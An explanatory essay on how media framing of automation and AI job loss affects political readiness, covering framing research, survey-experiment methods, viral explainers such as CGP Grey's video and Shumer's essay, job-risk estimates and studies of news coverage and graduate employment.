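# How Media Framing of Automation Affects Political Readiness for AI

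## How media attention and framing can affect politics

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. Power looms and factory robots are older examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to writing, programming and customer service, so office workers now worry about losing their jobs to machines, as factory workers have for generations. A machine usually takes over a single task, and most jobs consist of several, so automating one task does not always eliminate the job.

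Since the 2010s, video makers, essayists and journalists have told the public that machines will take most jobs, and many have added that no one can stop it. Whether these claims help a country prepare depends partly on how media messages affect politics, which researchers have studied for half a century.

To prepare for large AI-driven job loss, a society needs political readiness, which consists of concern, priorities, policy support, participation and laws. Researchers can measure each of these separately.

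| Part of readiness | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry that AI will destroy jobs | Share of people in a poll who call themselves worried |
| Priority | Issue salience: how important the issue is to a person compared with other issues | Rankings, or open questions about the country's most important problem |
| Policy support | Backing for a particular remedy | Answers on, say, longer unemployment benefits, ideally with the cost stated |
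| Participation | What people do about the issue | Votes, letters to representatives, union membership, protests |
| Enacted measures | What governments have adopted | Laws, budgets and working programmes |

A country can do well on one row and badly on another. It can even have enacted measures without anything in the other rows. For example, unemployment insurance dating from the 1930s can pay a laid-off bank clerk even if voters have never worried about AI.

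### Agenda-setting and priming

Agenda-setting means that more media coverage of an issue makes people think it is more important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the classic test in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues. They also measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town. Across the main issues, the correlation between the amount of coverage and the importance voters assigned was 0.967, out of a maximum of 1.

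That correlation compares a handful of issues, averaged over all the voters, so it cannot show that any one voter took her priorities from the news. It also cannot show the direction of influence, since editors may cover what their readers already care about. Ten years later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) complained in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* that the many follow-up studies had mostly produced confusion, including over which way the causation ran. They therefore ran experiments. They had volunteers watch evening newscasts over several days, and spliced extra stories about one problem, such as weak national defences, into some of the recordings. Viewers of the altered newscasts generally came to rate that problem as more important. This is much better evidence of cause than the Chapel Hill correlation, though it comes from small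 groups in an artificial setting.

Priming is the next step after agenda-setting. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, follow earlier work in defining it as "changes in the standards that people use to make political evaluations". For example, months of news about AI layoffs might make the issue more important to a voter. If she then judges the president by his handling of layoffs instead of by petrol prices, the coverage has primed her, even if her opinion of AI has not changed.

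### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, judgements and remedies stand out more than others. Two newspapers can therefore give AI layoffs equal space and still leave readers with different ideas about them. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) listed four functions of a frame: to define the problem, name the cause, judge it and propose a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, in which journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

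The same four functions apply to automation. For example, when a company replaces 300 call-centre workers with a chatbot, one reporter might write that technology has overtaken these workers, that this is sad but nobody's fault, and that they need retraining. Another might report the same event as a decision by managers who kept the savings for shareholders, call it unfair, and quote a union that wants a share of the money. Both reporters define the problem as lost jobs, but they differ on the cause, and their judgements and remedies largely follow from that.

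Not every frame has all four functions, and Entman argued that what a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. Omissions matter for inevitability claims, which state that an outcome will happen whatever people or governments choose. A writer who calls job loss inevitable rules out every remedy that would prevent it. The writer can still propose remedies that would compensate for it, such as a basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but has to mention them for the audience to think of them.

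Entman illustrates framing with a famous experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain option. When other people read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 would die, only 22% chose it.

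Messages about automation almost never differ in framing alone. Scheufele and Tewksbury object that many supposed framing studies compare messages with different content, which stretches the term "framing" to cover nearly all persuasion. The objection applies here. If one group reads that AI will destroy jobs and another reads that it will create them, the groups have received different information as well as different frames, and either could change their opinions. Such experiments can still show a message's effect, but they are weaker evidence of whether the frame or the information caused it.

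Readers also don't always adopt an article's frame. Entman stressed that people bring their own ideas to a text, and may miss a point that the writer repeats or seize on one that the writer buried. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) examined both the frames in AI coverage and the frames people use when they discuss AI. In coverage from March to October 2020, it found a "social progress" frame in 55% of items and a "Pandora's box" frame, of technology out of control, in 33%. Earlier research had linked new jobs with the progress frame and job losses with Pandora's box. Both frames also appeared when Americans were asked about AI and answered in their own words, and people who followed technology news were more likely to mention each of them. This is consistent with readers picking up frames from the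 news, but people who follow technology news also differ from others in many other ways.

Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting and priming, which affect whether we think about an issue, from framing, which affects how we think about it. McCombs, however, came to regard framing as a refined form of agenda-setting, in which coverage makes certain aspects of an issue prominent. Scheufele and Tewksbury also suspect that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, whereas framing probably requires some attention. If they are right, a person who scrolls past fifty headlines about AI and jobs could come to consider the issue more important without taking in anyone's account of who is responsible or what to do.

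### From message to law

A video or article can change government policy through six steps: message, concern, priority, policy preference, action, and law. Its effect can end at any step.

People can become more worried about AI without making it a higher political priority, because they may still put rent and health care ahead of it. Two people who both rank AI job loss first may want opposite policies, depending on whom they blame. Acting on a policy preference takes time and usually requires some belief that acting will help. Someone who comes away from a video frightened but convinced that nothing can be done may be less likely to act than before, and researchers have begun to test this. Even if the public mobilises, legislators still have to agree on a bill.

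The best evidence that framing affects attitudes more than behaviour is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which pooled 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames, as most people do when they follow a public argument. An experiment showing that a message about automation makes people anxious, or even makes them favour higher benefits, is therefore weak evidence that they will act on it.

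The links can operate in a different order. Officials sometimes legislate on expert advice before the public has noticed a problem, and a debate in parliament creates news, which may then raise concern. The chain is still useful for checking a claim about media influence, because using it requires identifying which link the evidence is about.

### How to read a survey experiment

Much of that evidence comes from survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups see different messages and researchers compare their answers. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,200 adults to two groups of 600. The treatment group reads a short article with a job-replacing frame, which presents AI as mainly taking over human work rather than creating new work. The control group reads about something unrelated. The researchers then ask everyone whether the government should raise unemployment benefits.

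If 50% of the control group and 58% of the treatment group say yes, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. Because chance alone decided who read the article, the groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences, which tend to be smaller in larger groups. Here the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, is about 2.4 to 13.6 points.

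Researchers should choose the group size beforehand with an eye to statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A common target is 80% power at the 5% level, where the 5% is the risk of declaring an effect when there is none. For a yes/no question the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

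where p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. The squared sum comes to about 7.85. For 50% against 58%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4936 ÷ 0.0064, or about 605 people per group, so the imaginary study is just about big enough. For 50% against 53% it gives 7.85 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 per group. The difference sits squared in the denominator, which is why small effects are so expensive to find.

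A null result from a small study doesn't prove that a message has no effect. With 600 people per group, a study would miss a real 3-point effect more than four times out of five. Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they detect. In the same study, only a difference of about 5.6 points or more would be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 3 points, any significant result in the right direction would be at least 1.8 times the true effect. Claims that a message works on one half of the public but not the other need even more caution, because detecting a difference between the effects in two equal subgroups takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

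Small studies are common in political science. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) collected over 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles. Under assumptions described in the paper as generous, it estimated that the median analysis had about 10% statistical power and that only about one test in ten had at least 80%.

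Even large, careful experiments usually measure opinions only a few minutes after the message. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, quotes earlier critics who thought the relevant period was "weeks, or months, not minutes", and notes the suspicion that some immediate effects are large only because respondents give the answer they think the researchers want. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, estimated that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of 2,588 people, compared one persuasive message with three. Repetition raised the durability of the effect after a week from 32% to 83%, but did not make the initial effect stronger. After eight weeks the advantage had vanished, and only 6% to 8% of people were still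 persuaded. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between American parties and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks.

A survey experiment shows a message once to people who might never have seen it otherwise. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on immigration and on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, with real government announcements on the same topics. The survey experiments increased knowledge and changed attitudes. The announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole, only on people who had come across the news. For example, if an article moves its readers by 8 points and one adult in ten reads it, national opinion moves by 0.8 points, which an ordinary poll would miss. Attention also matters.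 Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned registered voters in one city to a laboratory or a field experiment with newspaper material, and found significantly larger effects in the laboratory. Part of the gap seems to come from timing, since it narrowed when the delay between reading and answering was similar.

All this suggests that survey experiments exaggerate the effects of framing, but they can also understate them. Someone who follows the news may hear dozens of times a year, from sources she has chosen and trusts, that AI will take most jobs, and a single exposure in an experiment can't reproduce that. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect such cumulative effects in partisan media. The long-run effect of repeated exposure to automation stories is therefore largely unmeasured.

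In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran 35 experiments with 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a shared subject within one of eleven broad policy areas, which included jobs, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. Publication raised the number of Twitter posts in that policy area by 62.7% of an average day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week, and shifted the balance of opinion in them by 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. Because these were real readers who could have ignored the stories, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of a laboratory setting. However, posting on Twitter is among the forms of participation that take the least effort, and the average effect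 was approximately zero by the sixth day.

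## What viral explainers say about automation and jobs

In August 2014 CGP Grey, a pseudonymous YouTuber who makes explanatory videos, released *Humans Need Not Apply*, a 15-minute video arguing that machines will soon do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. It had 1.5 million views within three days (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*). Grey usually makes videos about whatever interests him, but he made this one to get people talking about automation, as he explained in *Is AI Still Doom?* (2024), an episode of his podcast Cortex. Entman's four functions of a frame (problem, cause, judgement and remedy) are useful for analysing the video.

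### The argument of "Humans Need Not Apply"

Grey defines the problem as many people becoming unemployable, meaning that no employer will have a reason to hire them for anything. Machines replaced muscles first, and workers moved into jobs that needed thinking. Software is now replacing thinking too, and Grey sees no other kind of work for them to move into. Transcript extracts in a 2014 forum post by Atlantic Pacf., *Humans Need Not to Apply*, show that he expected companies to have more reason to automate office work than low-skilled work, because office workers cost more and there are more of them. He dismisses creative work as an alternative, partly because so few people have ever made a living from it.

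HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply* reproduces a passage in which Grey makes the same point with horses. In the early 1900s, one horse tells another that it is worried about engines. The other replies that technology has always made life easier for horses, who now have comfortable city jobs instead of farm work and cavalry charges, so cars will surely create new jobs for them too. The horse population peaked in 1915 and then fell. Grey concludes that no law of economics guarantees more and better jobs for horses, and that the idea sounds reasonable only when it is about humans.

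The history of horses supports Grey's argument better than he suggests. In England, horse employment in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still carted goods to and from the station. Someone looking back in 1900 would have seen a century of new technology that kept horses busy. People often answer Grey that past automation scares all proved wrong. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind agrees that they did but still thinks work could run short.

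Several Hacker News commenters call the analogy misleading. One argues that horses were workers' tools, so they never had jobs to lose. Another points out that a horse is little more than a walking engine, whereas a person can cook, negotiate and learn a new trade. The second objection is stronger, but it holds only as long as machines are less flexible than people.

The analogy has a different flaw when applied to politics, because horses couldn't vote, join a union or own shares in a car company. RethinkX's *What do you mean by "this time we are the horses"?* defends the comparison as economics but concedes that horses had no say in what happened to them, while people can choose how to share the benefits. Grey's version leaves this out, so it gives viewers who identify with the horse no reason to think about what citizens could do.

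Towards the end, Grey lists the largest American occupations. The first relatively new one, computer programmer, is number 33, and the 32 above it make up 45% of jobs, as Barker explains in *Humans Need Not Apply*. Grey compares this with the Great Depression, when unemployment reached 25%. But the 45% is the share of workers who hold those jobs. Grey considers the work highly vulnerable, but he doesn't estimate how many of these workers would lose their jobs, or say when, beyond "soon enough". Leaving aside people already out of work, more than half of these workers (25 ÷ 45, or 56%) would have to lose their jobs and find no others before unemployment matched the Depression.

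Miessler's *How Vulnerable is Our Economy to Automation?* (2014) correctly repeated the number as a share of the workforce, but others inflated it. Atlantic Pacf. understood Grey to mean that at least 45% of employees could become unemployable, and the recruitment company CareerArc warned of a possible "45% unemployment crisis".

Grey argues that economics drives automation. He says unions may resist self-driving vehicles, but "Workers always lose and economics always wins", a line quoted in Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry*. The blog Kottke summarized the argument in *Humans need not apply*: automation is inevitable because technology improves faster than biology can and economics always wins.

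"Economics" here means many employers each deciding to cut costs. Those decisions depend on wages, taxes, safety rules and liability law, much of which governments control. Workers have also done better than Grey suggests. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast let employers bring in labour-saving machinery, and workers got part of the savings through protection from layoffs and a fund that paid for early retirement.

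Grey barely judges anyone. He says that people will be unemployable "through no fault of their own", and he doesn't blame their employers either. Vice's *Why automation today is like computers in the 1980s* noted that he called automation inevitable without saying whether to welcome or dread it.

He also proposes no remedy. He says that we are unprepared and need to start thinking now about what to do, but not who should do it or what the options are. When Fernhout shared *Humans Need Not Apply* on the technology site Slashdot, he said that people discussing it on Reddit had already brought up a basic income, which the video does not mention.

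Grey presents automation as inevitable and, less explicitly, mass unemployability as well, but he leaves open how society will respond, a point that is easy to miss. In the 2024 podcast he says that a video narrator can't keep telling viewers how confident he is in each statement without becoming tedious. A guess about taxis therefore sounds as certain as a fact about warehouses.

### How the 47% estimate became a forecast

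In September 2013, two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, released *The Future of Employment*, a working paper on which occupations computers could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill an occupation requires. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in them.

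The 47% figure therefore measures technical susceptibility. Frey and Osborne thought the technology might arrive in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. That also depends on machine prices, wages, and regulation.

Media coverage soon dropped the distinction. In January 2014 *The Economist* printed some of the probabilities in a table and described them as the chance that computerisation would lead to job losses within two decades. An article about Grey's video later that year, *Watch a dark video on automation and human work*, cited the magazine for the claim that 47% of jobs were at risk. It went on to name economists, actors and editors, though Frey and Osborne had put the probability for editors at about 6%.

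In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work, but surveys of individual workers show that tasks vary within occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, for instance, though about three-quarters of them do group work or have face-to-face contact with others. After allowing for such differences, Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. In a second OECD study in 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the figure at 14% across 32 countries and expected another 32% of jobs to change substantially.

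The gap between 47% and 9% comes mostly from how the researchers handled variation within occupations, so it is little help in predicting how fast technology will improve. None of the estimates is a forecast of unemployment. They also predate chatbots that can write and program, and Frey and Osborne counted creativity and social skill among the main obstacles to automation. The estimates are therefore not a good guide to which jobs are exposed in 2026.

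Frey did not think the outcome depended on technology alone. In a talk recorded by the University of Oxford (2019), he noted that most Americans wanted to limit how many machines businesses could use. He found this puzzling because mechanisation had made people much richer over the long run.

### Kurzgesagt, Amodei and Shumer

The 47% estimate reached a large new audience in 2017, when the German animation studio Kurzgesagt released *The Rise of the Machines*. The narrator says that almost half of American jobs "could potentially be automated" within two decades, which is closer to what Frey and Osborne meant than most press reports were. He argues that new industries no longer create enough jobs. General Motors employed more than 800,000 people in 1979 and made about $11 billion, while Google made about $14 billion in 2012 with 58,000. Americans worked 194 billion hours in both 1998 and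 2013, although output had risen by 42%.

Those comparisons are weaker than they sound. Two companies don't represent a whole economy, and the comparison of hours worked ends in 2013, when the United States was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. American employers added about 20 million jobs over the following decade.

Kurzgesagt is more careful than Grey about calling the outcome inevitable. The narrator says it is "far from certain that things will turn out negatively" and promises to discuss a basic income in a second video. A viewer hears that automation is already here but that its effect on society is still undecided.

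By 2025 the most prominent warnings came from people who run AI companies. In May of that year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that within one to five years, half of the entry-level jobs in white-collar work might be gone because of AI, and between 10% and 20% of workers might be unemployed. In the American labour force of about 170 million, that would be 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million at the time. The forecast was Amodei's own judgement, and he published no calculation behind it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed. Unlike Grey and Kurzgesagt, Amodei gave an unemployment rate and a deadline, so we will know by mid-2030 whether he was right.

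Amodei also wanted companies and governments to be honest with the public, and suggested that AI companies might pay around 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution. He compared AI to a train that people can steer but can't stop by standing in front of it, which presents the technology as inevitable but its effects as open to change.

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, published an essay on the social network X. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people thought that worries about a new virus were overblown. Shumer described handing his own technical work to AI and coming back to find it finished, quoted Amodei's forecast, and warned that no job done mainly on a screen was safe in the medium term. His remedies were for individuals, who should pay for the best AI tools, practise with them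 every day and build up savings. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, read the essay as a call to adopt AI with greater urgency. Shumer told CNBC that his "core message" was for workers to start using and experimenting with the tools, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

| Warning | Claimed scale | Date | Remedy | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 2014 | Large parts of the population unemployable | None ("soon enough") | Start thinking now | Automation is inevitable |
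| Kurzgesagt, 2017 | Machines could take almost half of US jobs | Within two decades | Basic income, in a second video | Machines are here, outcome open |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; 10–20% unemployment | 2026 to 2030 | Public honesty; a levy on AI revenue | Nobody can stop AI, but people can steer it |
| Shumer, 2026 | Most work done on a screen | Amodei's one to five years | Use AI, save money | Disruption is coming, but individuals can get ahead of it |

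Shumer's advice could help a reader keep her job for longer, but it does nothing for political readiness, because unemployment insurance would be the same even if everyone followed it. He also advises readers to buy AI products, and he sells one.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, called the tone and most of the conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argued that Covid spread regardless of institutions, whereas AI has to get past regulation, procurement, liability rules and slow-moving organisations. I think Pavón is right about AI but overstates the contrast, because governments' decisions about lockdowns and vaccines changed how many people Covid killed. If AI is like Covid, as Shumer suggests, that is a reason to prepare collectively.

 

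### The 2014 predictions in late 2026

Grey said on his podcast in 2024 that he had expected driverless cars to be as common as taxis within ten years, and admitted that his timeline had been "totally wrong". At the time, passengers could hail one in Phoenix or San Francisco, but hardly anywhere else. By 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling driverless rides to the public in several American cities, though most taxis still had a human driver.

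Grey's video said that self-driving cars don't need to be perfect, only better than people. He now calls this the "wrongest" thing in the video, because he had not appreciated how much people demand perfection from machines. Waymo's own studies have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, yet one accident can still take a whole fleet off the road. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise paused driverless operations across the country. Economic pressure may still put driverless cars on the road eventually, but state regulators can affect when and where that happens.

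Software went the other way. In 2024, Grey thought progress had been slower than he expected for years and then "terrifyingly fast". In the 2014 forum thread, one programmer wasn't worried about his job, because he thought a computer that could program as well as he did would be true AI. Programming was the only new occupation Grey had found near the top of his list, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

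Music is a more mixed case. Grey revealed in the video that a bot had written the background music, and said that listeners could not tell it from a human composer's. Atlantic Pacf. replied that the amount of music produced doesn't matter, since there is already more than anyone can hear. Both had a point. Anyone can now make a complete song within minutes using a program such as Suno, but the song still has to compete for listeners with all existing music.

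Grey correctly predicted much of what machines would be able to do, but he expected people to let them do it sooner than they have. His larger prediction, that large parts of the population will be unemployable, has no date, so continued employment cannot prove it wrong.

### What view counts can and cannot show

Shumer's essay had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026). Later counts passed 80 million. An interview with him, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), warned that X's numbers are not always reliable. Even accurate counts don't show how many people saw the essay, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can produce several. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* misread 72 million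 views as more than a third of the platform's users.

A view also doesn't mean that someone read the piece. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik was sure that very few people had finished the 5,000 words, and he started and stopped a dozen times himself. If Scheufele and Tewksbury are right that exposure alone can set an agenda while framing requires attention, 80 million views could have made AI more prominent in many people's minds without conveying Shumer's account of what to do about it.

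Vice covered Grey's video the day it came out, and Fortune reprinted Shumer's essay within about a day. This coverage shows that editors thought their readers would care, and it brought both messages to people who don't use YouTube or X. It can't show that either message created the interest. Vice described automation as a question that was already "increasingly haunting" people, and *The Economist* had run its table seven months before the video, although Grey believed in 2014 that people were not discussing automation enough.

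Grey's video has lasted longer than most news. AI4K12 lists *Humans Need Not Apply* as teaching material for middle school and above, and people at conferences still tell Grey that they first came across technological unemployment through it. But those people remembered the video and chose to approach him, so their accounts don't show how many viewers forgot it. To measure the video's effect, researchers would have had to randomise who saw it or when, as King and his colleagues did with newspaper articles, and nobody did so when it came out.

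Even attentive viewers could follow the argument and still think it didn't apply to them. Grey's podcast co-host remembers watching the video in 2014, thinking it was really good, and being certain that automation would never take his job.

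## What news coverage says and how it compares with the labour market

Viral essays reach many people at once, but newspapers and broadcasters cover AI every day. Researchers measure this coverage through content analysis, collecting articles by a fixed rule and counting particular features of them. Readers who know the topic mainly through Grey or Shumer may be surprised, for example, that leading newspapers hardly mentioned mass job loss before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

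### How a content analysis works

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers searched print editions from the two years up to November 2022 for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it turned up too many irrelevant articles, including some that matched only an author's initials. Of the 2,594 articles they found, 1,588 offered some view of AI and the rest only mentioned it.

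The codebook, which told coders how to classify each article, listed six frames. Coders recorded each frame they found, who was speaking, and in some cases whether the speaker was for or against AI. Job loss came under the negative side of an "economic consequences" frame, along with worries about falling behind other countries.

The researchers then check whether different coders classify the same text in the same way. Because coders sometimes agree by luck, the usual measure corrects for chance:

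κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Zai and colleagues trained eleven coders, whose agreement (κ) on frames was 0.70. With about ten options, coders would agree about 10% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.70 means they agreed about 73% of the time. That is reasonable for a subjective task, but small differences between frames are unreliable.

The researchers also used software to analyse the same newspapers. One program picked out the people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences. Another sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics with a positive, negative or neutral tone, and two of the researchers matched the topics to frames.

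| | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists' share of speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Politicians' share | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Business share | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists' share | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Scientific uncertainty frame | 16% | 8.3% |

The software overcounted politicians because it could not distinguish people who speak in an article from people it only mentions. It missed most journalists because reporters rarely name themselves. According to the paper, the two sets of speakers did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). But the reported test statistic, 56.2 with 7 degrees of freedom, implies a p-value far below 0.001, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

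The two methods also differed on tone. Human coders found mostly favourable views of AI's progress and its economic effects, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues suspect that the software scored words without taking account of their context. For example, an article about AI that detects tumours earlier may repeat "cancer" and "death" and still be good news. Software can process far more articles, but the human coding is better evidence of who speaks and what they think.

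### Cautious coverage and who gets quoted

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked for hype in AI coverage by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, with chance-corrected agreement generally above 0.80. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and costs dominated 37%. Few articles made grandiose promises, and more described AI as falling short of earlier expectations. The most common criticism, in over half of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

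Tone varied greatly with who was cited. When journalists cited only people with a stake in the product, such as its developers or sellers, 71% of articles mainly described benefits. The share fell to 46% when they also cited others, and to 12% when they cited only outsiders or nobody. The choice of sources may not have caused these differences, since an article that cites only a vendor is often reporting a product launch, which is likely to be positive anyway. Tone also varied by newspaper. Among articles that cited only interested parties, 38% in *The New York Times* emphasised costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

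Later coverage also seems to have been fairly critical. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis, up to September 2023, of *The New York Times*, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one. It found more nuanced and critical reporting than earlier accounts had assumed. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, used word-counting software to score 14,752 American articles. Their emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while their language about the future became more positive. Because the software counted words, the problem with context applies here too. The search also missed articles that mentioned "ChatGPT" but not "artificial intelligence", and such articles became more common after 2022.

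### How large the jobs frame is and whom it blames

Fear of massive job losses appeared in only 5 of the 208 articles (2.4%) that Vicsek and colleagues coded. This surprised them because such losses had been a prominent prediction in the 2010s. Some articles presented AI's slow progress as good news because it preserved jobs.

The figures from Zai and colleagues support the same conclusion. Economic frames made up 13.1% of those their human coders identified, and most were favourable. Unfavourable economic frames, only some of which concerned job loss, therefore made up less than 6.6% of the total.

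Both samples end before ChatGPT's release, after which AI coverage rose sharply, and the share about job loss could be much higher now. But the studies do show that, despite the viral explainers of the 2010s, mass unemployment had not become a regular topic of AI reporting in leading newspapers by 2022.

The best evidence on blame is indirect, because it covers ethical problems in general and not job loss specifically. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Societal and economic effects were the most frequent subjects. When articles said who was responsible for ethical problems, they named society more often than individuals, though "society" could include both employers and Congress.

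Journalists quoted few of the people who might have assigned blame differently. In the study by Zai and colleagues, citizens, interest groups, judges and soldiers together accounted for about 3% of the frames. Workers and unions would mostly count as citizens or interest groups. Among the frames that did not come from journalists, more than a third came from business.

### The dispute over graduate hiring

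In 2025 many outlets began to report that AI was taking jobs from new graduates. The media critic Conor Smyth thinks they exaggerated. He argues this in Smyth (2025), *AI job loss hype could serve as smokescreen for Trump recession*, an article for the watchdog group FAIR that Truthdig reprinted as *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’*. The article starts with a report in *The Atlantic* that unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.8%, against about 4% for all workers. *The Guardian*, ABC, PBS, CBS and *The New York Times* followed with similar stories.

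Smyth's main objection is that between 1.5 and 2 million Americans are laid off or fired in a typical month, so journalists can always find sad stories to illustrate a theory. He also drew on evidence collected by the economics writer Noah Smith:

- Graduates' unemployment had been getting worse relative to everyone else's since the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT.
- It had risen recently for men but fallen for women.
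- Among men it was concentrated in construction, which is an odd place for a chatbot to cause trouble.
- Technology companies had been hiring more graduates since late 2024.

By June 2025 the graduate rate was back down to 4.8%. Smyth thought that tariffs and federal job cuts mattered much more than AI, and that the AI story distracted from them. In Entman's terms, he was accusing journalists of naming the wrong cause. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss*, he said the distraction was probably unintended, and he didn't rule out a large effect from AI later.

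Smyth chose the headlines himself, so his article can't show how typical they were. They also varied in certainty. *The Guardian* asked a question and PBS wrote that AI "may be robbing" graduates of jobs, but CBS stated as fact that employers were replacing new hires with AI. CBS at least named employers as the decision-makers.

The best reply to Smyth came within weeks, when three Stanford economists released a study of payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The journalist Derek Thompson had already changed his mind about the question once, and in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* he considered changing it again.

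Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. They follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

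The 19% figure is easy to misreport because only 11 of the 21 missing workers reflect an actual fall in employment. The other ten reflect employment growth elsewhere.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to assist with them. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson said that language models learn from written knowledge, which is also what inexperienced graduates mostly have to offer.

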